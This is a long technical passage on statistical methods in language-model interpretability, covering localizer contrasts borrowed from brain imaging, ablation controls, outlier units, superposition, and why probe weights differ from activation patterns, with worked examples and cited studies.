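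Language-model researchers have the same problem when labels vary from token to token, such as whether a token is part of a block of code. They could shift the labels along the text, but activations also depend on position, and those on the first token often differ from those on any other. Pairing one text's activations with the labels of another text of the same length, as the INTENSE team did with mice, keeps each label at its original position.

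### Objections to computational nulls

Some researchers object that exploratory work needs no null because its purpose is to generate ideas for later testing. Méloux and colleagues concede this and treat such work as outside the scope of their argument. A researcher who uses a screen to choose 100 units for ablation can judge them by the ablation results. But the screen needs a null when the list itself is the finding, as in a claim that a model has 100 refusal neurons. Even in exploratory work, testing a few random networks takes little more work than running the prompts again, and can save weeks of following up units that respond only to vocabulary.

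Better methods may not remove these problems. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out dead-salmon artefacts is a very low bar, but they argue that even a correct method can return several incompatible explanations that fit the data equally well. Choosing between those explanations takes a more precise question or a different kind of data, often from interventions. Researchers also need nulls to find out whether a new method is an improvement. SAEs were supposed to give more meaningful units than neurons, and high interpretability scores seemed to confirm this until Heap and colleagues found similar scores for SAEs trained on random transformers.

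## Selectivity: units that respond more to one kind of input

A unit is selective for one kind of input if it responds more strongly to that kind than to a stated alternative, so its selectivity depends on the alternative chosen. For example, a unit with an average activation of 3 on English sentences, 2 on strings of made-up words and 3 on computer code is selective for sentences over made-up words but not over code.

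A unit can be selective without responding exclusively to one kind of input. The unit above responds to made-up words two-thirds as strongly as to sentences. Selectivity also differs from necessity. A unit is necessary for a task if the model does the task worse without it. If two units are equally selective for sentences and either one is enough for later layers, removing just one changes nothing. A unit that has the same value on every input is not selective, but later layers may still depend on that value. A screen measures selectivity. Researchers test necessity with ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with zero, a mean or another value.

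Many searches for selective units in language models use a localizer, a fixed pair of stimulus sets, to find the units that respond more to one set than the other. The method and many of the stimuli come from brain imaging.

### The language localizer in brain imaging

Language areas sit in slightly different places in different people, so averaging many brains at one location mixes voxels that respond to language with voxels that do not. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, avoided this by locating the areas in each person separately. Their volunteers read sentences and lists of pronounceable non-words, such as "boker" and "driles". The two sets had similar low-level properties, so comparing responses to them should pick out voxels that respond to the meaning of words and sentences rather than to any string of letters.

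Thirty-seven people took part in three experiments. In one, they only read, and the sentences may have held their attention better than the non-words. In another, they also had to remember what they read. Non-words are harder to remember, so an effect of effort would have produced more activity for non-words, but the sentences still activated areas similar to those in the reading-only experiment.

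The team mapped the significant voxels in each person at a false discovery rate of 0.05. When they overlaid the maps of 25 people, no voxel was significant in more than 18. They used the overlay to draw broad zones, then selected each person's significant voxels within each zone. Sixteen zones contained such voxels in at least 80% of the people.

The team left one scanning run out of this selection and used it to measure the responses. They also checked whether the regions responded more to sentences than to rest, and whether the difference between sentences and non-words recurred in new volunteers, both when reading and when listening. The team kept 13 regions, ten that passed every check and three that each narrowly failed one.

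Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the current method in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*. Within each of five zones in the left hemisphere, they select the 10% of voxels with the highest t-statistics. Because this rule always selects some voxels, the team chose voxels using one run and measured their responses in another. They also gave the volunteers a demanding spatial memory task and found no response above baseline in the chosen voxels, which shows they do not respond to mental effort in general.

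### The same contrast in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the localizer to 18 language models. They used all 240 sentences and 240 non-word strings from the brain-imaging materials, although a human volunteer sees only 48 of each. Their units were the residual-stream coordinates at the output of every layer, which total 131,072 in a model the size of Llama 3 8B. They recorded each unit's value at the last token, computed Welch's t for sentences against non-words, and defined the model's language network as the 1% of units with the highest positive t values.

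The team selected units without a significance threshold. They corrected for the number of tests only in a separate index of each layer's selectivity. They calculated this index by summing 1 − p over the layer's units that were significant after false discovery rate correction, then dividing by the total number of units in the layer.

The sentences and non-word strings are less well matched for a language model than for a person in a scanner. Every sentence and string has 12 items, but a tokenizer usually splits a non-word into several tokens. The team therefore cut every stimulus to at most 12 tokens. This keeps nearly all of a sentence but probably removes most of the items in a non-word string, and may cut the last remaining one partway through. A unit that distinguishes whole words from fragments would count as a language unit.

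The selected units generalised to new stimuli. Like the human language areas, they responded most to new sentences and least to new non-word strings. Their responses to scrambled sentences and to sentences with made-up nouns and verbs fell in between. The units also responded less to arithmetic and C++ code than to sentences. Random units had a different pattern.

To test necessity, the team set the selected units to zero in ten models and compared the damage with that from an equal number of randomly chosen units. They used three benchmarks. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE tests broader understanding, such as judging whether a review is positive. These are the average scores across the ten models and three benchmarks:

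| Share of units set to zero | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

The effect of removing these units varied widely between models. Removing 46 units from Gemma-2B lowered its average score by 24 points, while removing 163 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by less than 2. With 1% of units removed, six of the ten models scored between 49% and 56% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated "fool" over and over without these units, but finished the sentence normally when random units were removed instead.

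These results show that the selected units matter far more than random ones, but not that they matter only for language. In people, damage confined to the language areas often leaves arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. A language model, however, receives every task as text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot perform any task without its language units. An ablation that destroyed the model in general would give the same result.

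### Outlier units and the harm done by zero

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that general damage of this kind could explain the result. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A few outlier units have activations up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer.
2. Methods that select units by differences in activation tend to pick outliers, because their activations are large in general.
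3. Setting outliers to zero ruins a model's performance. Even storing their values less precisely does severe damage.
4. The drop in language scores may therefore come from the loss of outliers, and not from the loss of a language network.

Large activations alone do not raise a unit's t-statistic. Suppose a unit averages 0.5 on sentences and 0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. With 240 stimuli of each kind, its t is 5.5. If all its activations were 20 times as large, the difference in means would be 10, but the standard deviation would be 20 and t would still be 5.5. Adding a constant to every activation also leaves t unchanged. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t. Ranking by the raw difference in means would have favoured units with unusually large activations.

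An outlier can still get a high t if its activation differs slightly but consistently between the two sets. Suppose it averages 20.5 on sentences and 20 on non-words, again with a standard deviation of 1. Its t is also 5.5, so it ranks the same as the ordinary unit with averages of 0.5 and 0. Ablation sets both units to zero. The ordinary unit typically has that value on non-words, but for the outlier it is 20 standard deviations below the usual range, and the change is about 40 times the difference that led to its selection.

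Setting a few large coordinates to zero also changes the others, because most transformers rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard size before each attention layer and MLP. If five of 4,096 coordinates have a size of 20 and the rest a size of 1, setting the five to zero makes every other coordinate about 22% larger after rescaling. Later layers then receive vectors unlike any from training, and they may fail even if the five coordinates carried no information about the input.

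The objection therefore holds in a narrower form. Outliers have no automatic advantage in the ranking, but a few of them on the list could account for much of the damage. The residual stream makes this more likely. Each layer adds to the stream without replacing it, so a coordinate that is selective after one layer tends to be selective after the next, and one outlier coordinate could take up many places on the list.

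Random units are a weak control for this. If a model had five outlier units in each of 32 layers (160 in all), a random 0.125% of its units would include 0.2 of them on average, and a random 1% would include 1.6. In Gemma-2B, removing a random 0.5% of units lowered the average score by less than 1 point, but removing a random 1% lowered it by 9. One of the three random draws may have included a crucial unit, though the averages alone are not enough to confirm this. A fairer control would use units with equally large activations that are not selective for sentences.

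Researchers can also replace a unit's activation with a value other than zero. Hanna and colleagues consider the unit's mean less harmful, although it can still produce unnatural activations. They prefer activation patching, which inserts the value the unit had on another input. In the localizer experiment, a researcher could run the model on a sentence but give each selected unit its value from a non-word string. This would remove the difference that the localizer detected and keep an outlier activation close to its usual size.

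Whatever the replacement value, a drop in performance after ablation can show that some of the removed units are necessary, but not that they are sufficient for the task or that the list of units is complete. For this reason, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of connections that can do a task while the rest of the network runs on a contrasting input. They ranked connections by a gradient-based estimate of importance in five models, for five grammar tasks and five tasks involving reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation.

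The circuits for two grammar tasks typically shared 15% of their combined connections, compared with 11% for a grammar task and a non-grammar task. This offers little support for a single language network. But the grammar circuits performed other grammar tasks better than non-grammar tasks, so grammar tasks may share some mechanisms despite the small overlap between their circuits.

### Reasoning and theory-of-mind units

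Brain imagers have localizers for other abilities too. The multiple demand network is a set of regions that respond more to hard tasks than to easy ones. The theory-of-mind network responds when people think about what others believe. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* describes the localizer for this network, which contrasts stories about false beliefs with stories about false physical states, such as an outdated photograph.

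AlKhamissi and colleagues tried both contrasts on ten instruction-tuned models. For reasoning, they compared 100 hard and 100 easy arithmetic problems, then tested the ablated models on MATH, a set of four-choice mathematics questions. Removing the top 1% of units lowered the average score from 37.5% to 34.3%, while removing random units lowered it to 35.7%. Three models showed the expected pattern of larger losses on harder questions. One of them, Llama-2-13B, had scored only 29% before ablation, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little ability to lose.

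To select units for theory of mind, they compared ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories. They then tested the models on ToMi, which asks where a character will look for an object that someone has moved. On the false-belief questions, removing the selected units lowered the average score from 61.7% to 50.9%, while removing random units lowered it to 53.8%. In Mistral-7B, the score fell by 15 points without the selected units and by 10 without random ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing random units lowered the score from 82% to 47%, while removing the selected units lowered it only to 77%.

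In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also take images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used the same stories and arithmetic problems, set 1% of units to zero, and tested each ability on three benchmarks. They compared the effect of zeroing the units with the highest t-statistics with that of zeroing random units or those with the lowest t-statistics.

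Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than removing the control units on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing either the top or the random ones. Removing the arithmetic units lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

The bottom units have strongly negative t-statistics, which means they respond more to easy problems than to hard ones. They may well matter for arithmetic, so the result for them is less strange than it looks. Jamaa and colleagues treat them as the units least involved in the task, but a unit that ignores the contrast has a t-statistic near zero. The comparison with random units avoids this problem and is stronger evidence against the localizer.

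Ten stories of each kind are also too few to identify single units reliably. With ten per group, a unit would need a Cohen's $d$ of about 3.5 to pass a Bonferroni correction for 131,072 tests. The language localizer uses 240 stimuli per group, so a $d$ of about 0.47 is enough.

The top-1% rule returns 1,310 units in either case. If no unit responded differently to the two kinds of story, and the units varied independently, every selected unit would still have a $d$ above about 1.1 by chance. If instead 1,000 units had a true $d$ of 0.5, only about 90 of them would be selected, and the other 1,200 or so selected units would have no true effect. With 240 stimuli per group, nearly all 1,000 would be selected.

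A list like this is close to a random sample, so disabling its units should do about as much damage as disabling random ones, which is roughly what Jamaa and colleagues found. Disabling the arithmetic units did more harm to theory of mind, perhaps because 100 problems per group give a more reliable list. Ten stories can be enough in a brain scanner because researchers look for large regions in known places, where neighbouring voxels provide corroborating evidence.

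More stories of the same type would reduce the noise, but the two groups of stories would still differ in more than theory of mind. The false-belief stories are about people, whereas the false-photograph stories have no human characters, so a unit that responds to any mention of a person would look like a theory-of-mind unit. Similarly, the hard arithmetic problems use numbers from 100 to 200 and the easy ones use numbers from 1 to 20, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers would separate the hard problems from the easy ones perfectly without doing any arithmetic. The arithmetic localizer performed poorly even with 100 problems per group, so sample size cannot be the only reason for the failures.

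### Units for grammatical agreement

Sentence pairs that differ in one respect allow a cleaner contrast. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* takes its pairs from BLiMP, which has 1,000 for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Each pair has one correct sentence and one with an error. The researchers tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and, using the selection method described earlier, listed the top 1% of units separately for each phenomenon.

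They first checked whether the selection was repeatable by choosing units separately on two halves of the pairs. Averaged over the models, the two lists shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. BLiMP's sentences were generated automatically, so both halves contain similar wording, which probably raises the overlap. Lists from BLiMP also overlapped with lists from three other benchmarks more than expected by chance. One of the three had only 40 pairs, and the lists from its two halves matched poorly, which the researchers attribute to the small sample.

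A further control tested whether the method selects the same outlier units regardless of the contrast. The researchers took only the correct sentences, randomly labelled half of them as errors, and repeated the selection on two halves. The two lists shared 1.03% of their units, so the method does not keep selecting the same outliers. This is expected, because a t-statistic does not depend on the scale of a unit's activations. The control cannot rule out outliers whose activations change when a sentence contains an error.

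The researchers then compared the lists for different phenomena. Lists for subject–verb agreement ("the keys are") shared 40% of their units on average with one another and 9% with lists from other categories. Lists for determiner–noun agreement ("these keys") shared 69% with one another, and lists for pronouns such as "herself", which must match the noun they refer to, shared 23%. Lists from two different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement and non-agreement lists shared 6% to 8%. No model had a unit that was on the lists for all 67 phenomena.

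The researchers conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside language models. They found a similar pattern in Russian and, less consistently, in Chinese. Across 57 languages, the units for subject–verb agreement overlapped more when two languages had similar grammar.

Another control makes the interpretation less certain. The researchers replaced a noun or verb in correct sentences with a different word of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. Of the units that responded to this change, 13% were also agreement units. That is slightly less than the overlap between types of agreement, but more than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words in general.

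To test whether the units were necessary, the researchers selected them using half the sentence pairs, set them to zero, and measured how often the model still preferred the correct sentence in the other half. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Share of units set to zero | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
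| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

Removing the selected 0.5% of units did more than five times as much damage as removing a random 0.5%. At 5%, it did only 1.2 times as much, so most of the loss came from removing that many units, regardless of which ones. The longer list also includes units with weaker responses, and a random 5% is more likely than a random 0.5% to contain units essential to everything the model does.

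The averages also hide large differences between models. With 1% of units removed, accuracy fell by 21 points in Gemma and 13 in Mistral, but by only 4 on average in the other five. In DeepSeek it fell by less than 1 point, even though the selection method was the same in every model.

The researchers repeated the 1% ablation, setting the units to a mean activation instead of zero. The loss was 7.88 points for selected units and 5.82 for random ones, so the difference shrank from about 6 points to 2. This does not settle the question of outliers, because the mean was a single average over all units in all layers, and it was close to zero in five of the seven models. In those models, an outlier with a typical activation of 20 would still have dropped to nearly zero. A stricter test would set each unit to its own mean.

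Across the 67 phenomena, the correlation between how repeatable a phenomenon's list was and how much ablation impaired that phenomenon was only 0.16, too weak to distinguish from chance.

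## When a behaviour is spread over many units

Removing the agreement units hardly affected DeepSeek, perhaps because that model spreads grammatical agreement over more than the 1% of units on the list. Testing units separately works best when a few of them carry most of the information about a behaviour. When thousands each carry a little, the tests may find nothing, or so many units that the list is of little use.

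### Distributed codes, polysemantic units and superposition

In a distributed code, the network represents a property or behaviour by a pattern across many units, and no single unit reliably indicates it. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated properties, like the neuron mentioned earlier that responds to academic citations and Korean text. Distributed codes and polysemantic units tend to occur together, because spreading many properties over the same units makes those units respond to many properties. Superposition is the narrower claim that a network represents more properties than it has units by using overlapping directions.

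Earlier papers had speculated about this, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) named it and demonstrated it in tiny networks. Each network had to compress five properties of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover all five. When the properties were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

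Overlap causes interference, because one active property makes those that overlap with it appear slightly active too. If the properties are rare, they seldom occur together, and a nonlinear function can remove the small errors. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, so large networks have room for many properties with little overlap.

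A single unit can encode two properties that rarely occur together if its activation is the first minus the second. A positive value then indicates the first property and a negative value the second. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, whereas a linear decoder leaves at least half of each property's variance unexplained.

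Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because a network could represent its properties as perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several properties even though the directions don't overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore defines superposition by the directions, which must overlap while a single decoder still recovers every property to a stated accuracy.

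Some recent work suggests that neurons are better units than the hypothesis implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends learning as much as possible from neurons before turning to learned units, and suggests that newer MLP designs may let a model represent more properties while keeping its activations sparse. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that some units in transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP, each follow one MLP neuron. Only those units reappeared when training started from a different random seed. How widely a model spreads a behaviour therefore has to be checked case by case.

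### How spreading weakens the evidence

Suppose the average activations for refused and answered prompts lie $\delta$ standard deviations apart along one direction, and $k$ units contribute equally to that direction. A direction has length 1, so its entry for each of these units is $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the difference within any one unit is $\delta/\sqrt{k}$. If the units' noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1, the noise along the direction also has a standard deviation of 1. With $n$ prompts per group, the standard error of a difference in means is $\sqrt{2/n}$ in both cases, so the expected t-statistics are

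$$t_{\text{direction}} \approx \delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}, \qquad t_{\text{unit}} \approx \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

Spreading a difference over $k$ units divides each unit's t-statistic by $\sqrt{k}$. With $\delta = 1$, $n = 100$ and $k = 100$ in a layer of 4,096 units, the direction has a t-statistic of about 7.1, and each of the 100 units has a t-statistic of about 0.7. The Bonferroni threshold for 4,096 tests is about 4.4, so only about one such screen in a hundred would find any of the 100 units.

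More prompts help, but slowly:

| Prompts per group | Expected t, direction | Expected t, one unit | Units found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 32 | 3.2 | 11 |
| 3,800 | 44 | 4.4 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 71 | 7.1 | more than 99 |

Each of the 100 units has an even chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold at about 3,800 prompts per group. If one unit carried the whole difference, the same formula would give 38, though in practice a few more would be needed because the t-distribution has thicker tails in small samples. The required number of prompts is proportional to $k$, the number of units that share the difference. Benjamini–Hochberg lowers this requirement a little. At 2,000 prompts per group, it would find about 37 of the 100 units, compared with 11 for Bonferroni.

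With 20,000 prompts per group, practically all 100 units pass, but each has a Cohen's $d$ of only 0.1, meaning that a refused prompt has a higher activation than a prompt from the other group 53% of the time. A minimum effect size of 0.5 would remove them all, even though the direction they form has a $d$ of 1. If the difference were spread over all 4,096 units in the layer, the screen would need about 156,000 prompts per group to have a 50% chance of finding any given unit, and a complete list would include all of them.

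In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to harmful requests. They compared 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts with a Welch test on every MLP neuron, more than a million in one of their models, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg. They report that almost every neuron differed significantly between the two groups, so they ranked the neurons by how often a harmful prompt activated them more than a harmless one, and kept the top 1,000 or 2,500. They also discarded neurons whose average activation on general-knowledge questions was more than halfway from the harmless average to the harmful one. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so differences in wording and format probably account for some of the significant neurons.

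The formulas above assume independent noise, which overstates the direction's advantage. If the 100 units' noise has a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the standard deviation along the direction grows from 1 to $\sqrt{1 + 99 \times 0.1} = 3.3$. At 100 prompts per group, the direction's t falls from 7.1 to 2.1 while each unit's stays at 0.7, so combining the units increases t by a factor of three instead of ten.

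### Behaviours that depend on a combination

More prompts do not help when a behaviour depends on how two properties combine. Suppose prompts are in English or French and ask for a reply in English or French, with all four combinations equally common. The behaviour label records whether the model switches language. One unit is active when the prompt is in French, and another when the requested reply is in French. Half the prompts that lead to a switch are in French, and so are half of those that don't, so the prompt-language unit has the same average in both groups. The same is true of the reply-language unit, even though the two units together determine the label exactly.

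This relation is called exclusive-or. A linear probe on both units also fails, because no weighted sum of their activations separates the two groups. Adding the product of the two activations to the regression solves the problem, but a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs, which raises the Bonferroni threshold to about 5.8. A later layer might contain a unit for the switch, since the model has to act on it. An ordinary screen would find that unit, so a null result in one layer is no evidence about the next.

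A similar cancellation can happen inside one unit. Suppose a unit's activation rises for requests about weapons and falls for requests about other people's private data, and the model refuses both. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the rises and falls average to zero, even though the unit predicts refusal well. A test on absolute values would detect this unit.

### Units that pass because of another property

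A polysemantic unit can also pass a screen for a reason that has little to do with the behaviour. Suppose a neuron responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text, and an HTTP request raises its activation by 5. Suppose also that 20% of refused prompts ask for help with hacking and contain an HTTP request, against 2% of answered prompts. With noise of standard deviation 1 and 500 prompts per group, Welch's t is about 7.9. The neuron passes any standard correction for multiple testing, but it would not activate on a refused question about poisons and would activate on a harmless question in Korean.

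Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found many such neurons in the Pythia models. They looked for neurons that respond to compound words such as "prime factors" but not to other pairs containing one of the two words, and many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. When the researchers recorded one of these neurons over ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would have concluded that the neuron detects German.

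Another of their neurons seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with a score above 0.95 out of 1 on the test data. But less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The comparison tokens in the test data were chosen at random, so they included too few headings to reveal this. A researcher can guard against this mistake by running each selected unit on a large sample of ordinary text, which may contain properties that the screen's prompts lacked.

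### Results that change when the space rotates

A screen can give different results for the same information depending on which coordinates it tests. Suppose unit A has a $d$ of 1 for refusal, unit B has a $d$ of 0, and their noise is independent. With 50 prompts per group, A has an expected t of 5 and passes the threshold of 4.4. Rotating the two coordinates by 45 degrees gives the new units $(A+B)/\sqrt2$ and $(A-B)/\sqrt2$. Each has a $d$ of 0.71 and an expected t of 3.5, so neither is likely to pass.

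In the residual stream, such a rotation need not change the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues explain that multiplying word vectors by an invertible matrix, and the weights that read them by its inverse, gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. *ARO* (2026) describes an exact version for transformers that rescale the stream by its overall length. Rotating the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it leaves the output unchanged for every input. A screen could therefore produce completely different lists of significant coordinates for two models that behave identically on every prompt.

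MLP neurons do not have this freedom, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis. They say this makes properties more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

In trained models, residual-stream coordinates are less arbitrary than the symmetry suggests. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that some coordinates have systematically different statistics from the rest of the space. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) repeats an earlier explanation, that Adam, the usual training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. A screen of the residual stream can therefore find coordinates that stand out, and the random-rotation null can confirm that they do, but they may stand out more because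 of the training algorithm than because the model's computation requires it.

The screen's results depend on the choice of coordinates. A linear probe avoids this problem, even if training penalises the sum of squared weights, but not if training penalises the sum of absolute weights, because that sum also depends on the coordinates. Methods that use this penalty to produce short lists of units therefore have the same problem.

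### Marginal and conditional association

A mass-univariate screen measures marginal association, the link between a unit and the behaviour ignoring all other units. A regression on many units measures conditional association, the link that remains with the other units held fixed. A unit can have a strong marginal association and a weak conditional one, or the reverse.

Suppose unit 1 rises by 1 when the model refuses, but also varies strongly with the formality of the prompt. Unit 2 varies only with formality:

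$$x_1 = \text{refusal} + F + e_1, \qquad x_2 = F + e_2$$

Here refusal is 0 or 1, $F$ is formality, which is unrelated to refusal and has a standard deviation of 3, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 prompts per group, unit 1 has an expected t of only 2.3, because the variation in formality is large compared with the effect of refusal. Unit 2 has an expected t of 0. Formality cancels in the difference $x_1 - x_2$, which has an expected t of 10.

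A probe trained on both units gives them almost equal and opposite weights. Unit 2 contains no information about refusal, but it gets a large weight because it lets the probe subtract the noise from unit 1. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. In this example, the screen misses unit 1, which carries the signal, and the probe's large weight on unit 2 wrongly suggests that unit 2 carries it too.

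The sign of a weight doesn't show whether a variable is a suppressor. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives an example in which one brain connection equals a cognitive score minus head motion and another equals head motion. Adding the two recovers the score exactly, so both get a weight of +1, although the second only cancels the motion in the first.

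Redundant units cause the opposite disagreement. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.99 and both rise before a refusal, each has a strong marginal association with refusal. In a regression on both, each coefficient's standard error is about seven times what it would be if the neurons were uncorrelated. Both coefficients may therefore be non-significant, even though removing both neurons would make the regression's predictions much worse.

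A conditional association shows whether a unit adds anything to a particular set of other units, so it also changes with that set and is hard to interpret unless the set is reported. The marginal association, which shows whether the unit varies with the behaviour, stays the same whichever other units the researcher tests.

### Why a probe's weights are not a map

A linear probe can succeed where a screen fails, since it adds up thousands of weak signals. But its largest weights do not reliably show where the behaviour is located. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon could remove tissue that has no role in a function and miss tissue that does.

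In the paper's main example, two classes differ by 3 in channel 1 and not at all in channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone, and 0.92 for the classifier's weighted sum. The large weight on channel 2 helps the classifier predict the class, but it doesn't show which channel contains the signal.

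Haufe and colleagues distinguish filters from patterns. A filter $w$ is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the channels, and it has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise. A pattern $a$ describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a probe with a single output $\hat s = w^\top x$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\,w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Each entry of $a$ is proportional to the covariance between one channel and the probe's output. In the example, this gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0), which correctly assigns the signal to channel 1.

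Applied to a least-squares probe trained on every unit, the formula gives the same map as the mass-univariate screen, apart from scale. The probe's weights are $w = \Sigma_x^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(x, y)$, where $y$ is the label. Multiplying by $\Sigma_x$ cancels the inverse and leaves $\operatorname{Cov}(x, y)$, the covariance of each unit with the label. The probe adds its prediction accuracy, which shows how much information the units hold together.

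The team tested several methods on 100 simulated datasets of 64 channels, in which 10% of the recording was signal, 60% a distractor and 30% noise. They measured how well each method's map correlated with the true location of the signal:

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, unpenalised probe | 0.44 |
| Weights, probe with a penalty on absolute weights | 0.65 |
| Weights, probe with a penalty on squared weights | 0.76 |
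| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label, or converted probe weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |

Correlation did worse than covariance because the distractor overlapped with the signal in one area, where it added variance that lowered the correlation but left the covariance unchanged. The t-statistic is a function of the correlation, so ranking by t will also rank units too low if they carry a behaviour alongside other strong signals. This is another reason to report the raw difference in means.

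Penalising the weights so that most of them became zero did not make them a reliable map of which channels contain the signal. A sparse filter can extract a signal that is present in many channels, and extracting a signal that is present in only one may require many non-zero weights. So a behaviour may depend on many units even when only a few weights are non-zero.

### Pattern analysis in brain imaging

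Brain imaging researchers also disagreed about whether to look for single locations or patterns. Some thought the areas for faces and scenes were specialised modules. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) argued in *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex* that a wide stretch of cortex instead represents every category by its own pattern of strong and weak responses.

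Haxby and colleagues scanned six people as they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images. For each person, they used a voxel-by-voxel test to select the voxels whose response differed between categories, and split the recordings into even and odd runs. They then compared categories in pairs. A comparison of chairs with shoes, for example, counted as correct if the pattern for chairs in the even runs correlated more with the pattern for chairs in the odd runs than with the pattern for shoes. They reached 96% accuracy.

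The high accuracy could have come from a few voxels that respond strongly to one category. So for each pair of categories, the team removed all voxels that responded most to either one. Accuracy was still 94%. With only the small area that responded most to faces, accuracy was 83%, and better than chance for every category except shoes. A list of the strongest voxels for each category would have left out most of the places where the researchers could read the category.

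The same method works for the residual stream. In the earlier example, a difference of one standard deviation is spread over 100 of 4,096 units. With 2,000 prompts per group, a Bonferroni-corrected screen finds about 11 of them. Suppose the researcher instead splits the prompts into two halves and computes every unit's refused-minus-answered difference in each half. The two sets of differences have an expected correlation of about 0.11. If the units are independent, the standard error under chance is about 0.016, so this correlation is about seven standard errors from zero. That is strong evidence that the layer distinguishes the two groups, but it doesn't show which units are responsible.

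Interpreting a pattern is also harder than detecting one. Cowell and Cottrell trained a neural network model on six categories of photographs from an earlier brain study and ran pattern analyses on one of its layers. The results agreed with those of Haxby and colleagues, and also with those of a later study that appeared to contradict Haxby's. If one network can produce both sets of findings, researchers can't use the findings alone to choose between the theories they had attached to them.

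### Testing one unit while accounting for all the others

Pattern analysis gives up on naming individual voxels. Another response keeps the test for each location but adds all the other locations to the model. An ordinary regression can't do this when locations outnumber people, so Couvy-Duchesne, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Parsimonious model for mass-univariate vertexwise analysis*, borrowed a mixed model from genetics:

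$$y = x_j b_j + X\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \beta \sim N(0, \sigma_\beta^2 I)$$

Here $y$ is a trait, such as body mass index, and $x_j$ is the measurement at one vertex, a point on the surface of the brain. $X$ contains the measurements at all vertices. The model assumes that the entries of $\beta$ all come from one bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates only the curve's width rather than each entry freely. Testing $b_j$ then shows whether vertex $j$ is associated with the trait after accounting for the joint contribution of the whole brain.

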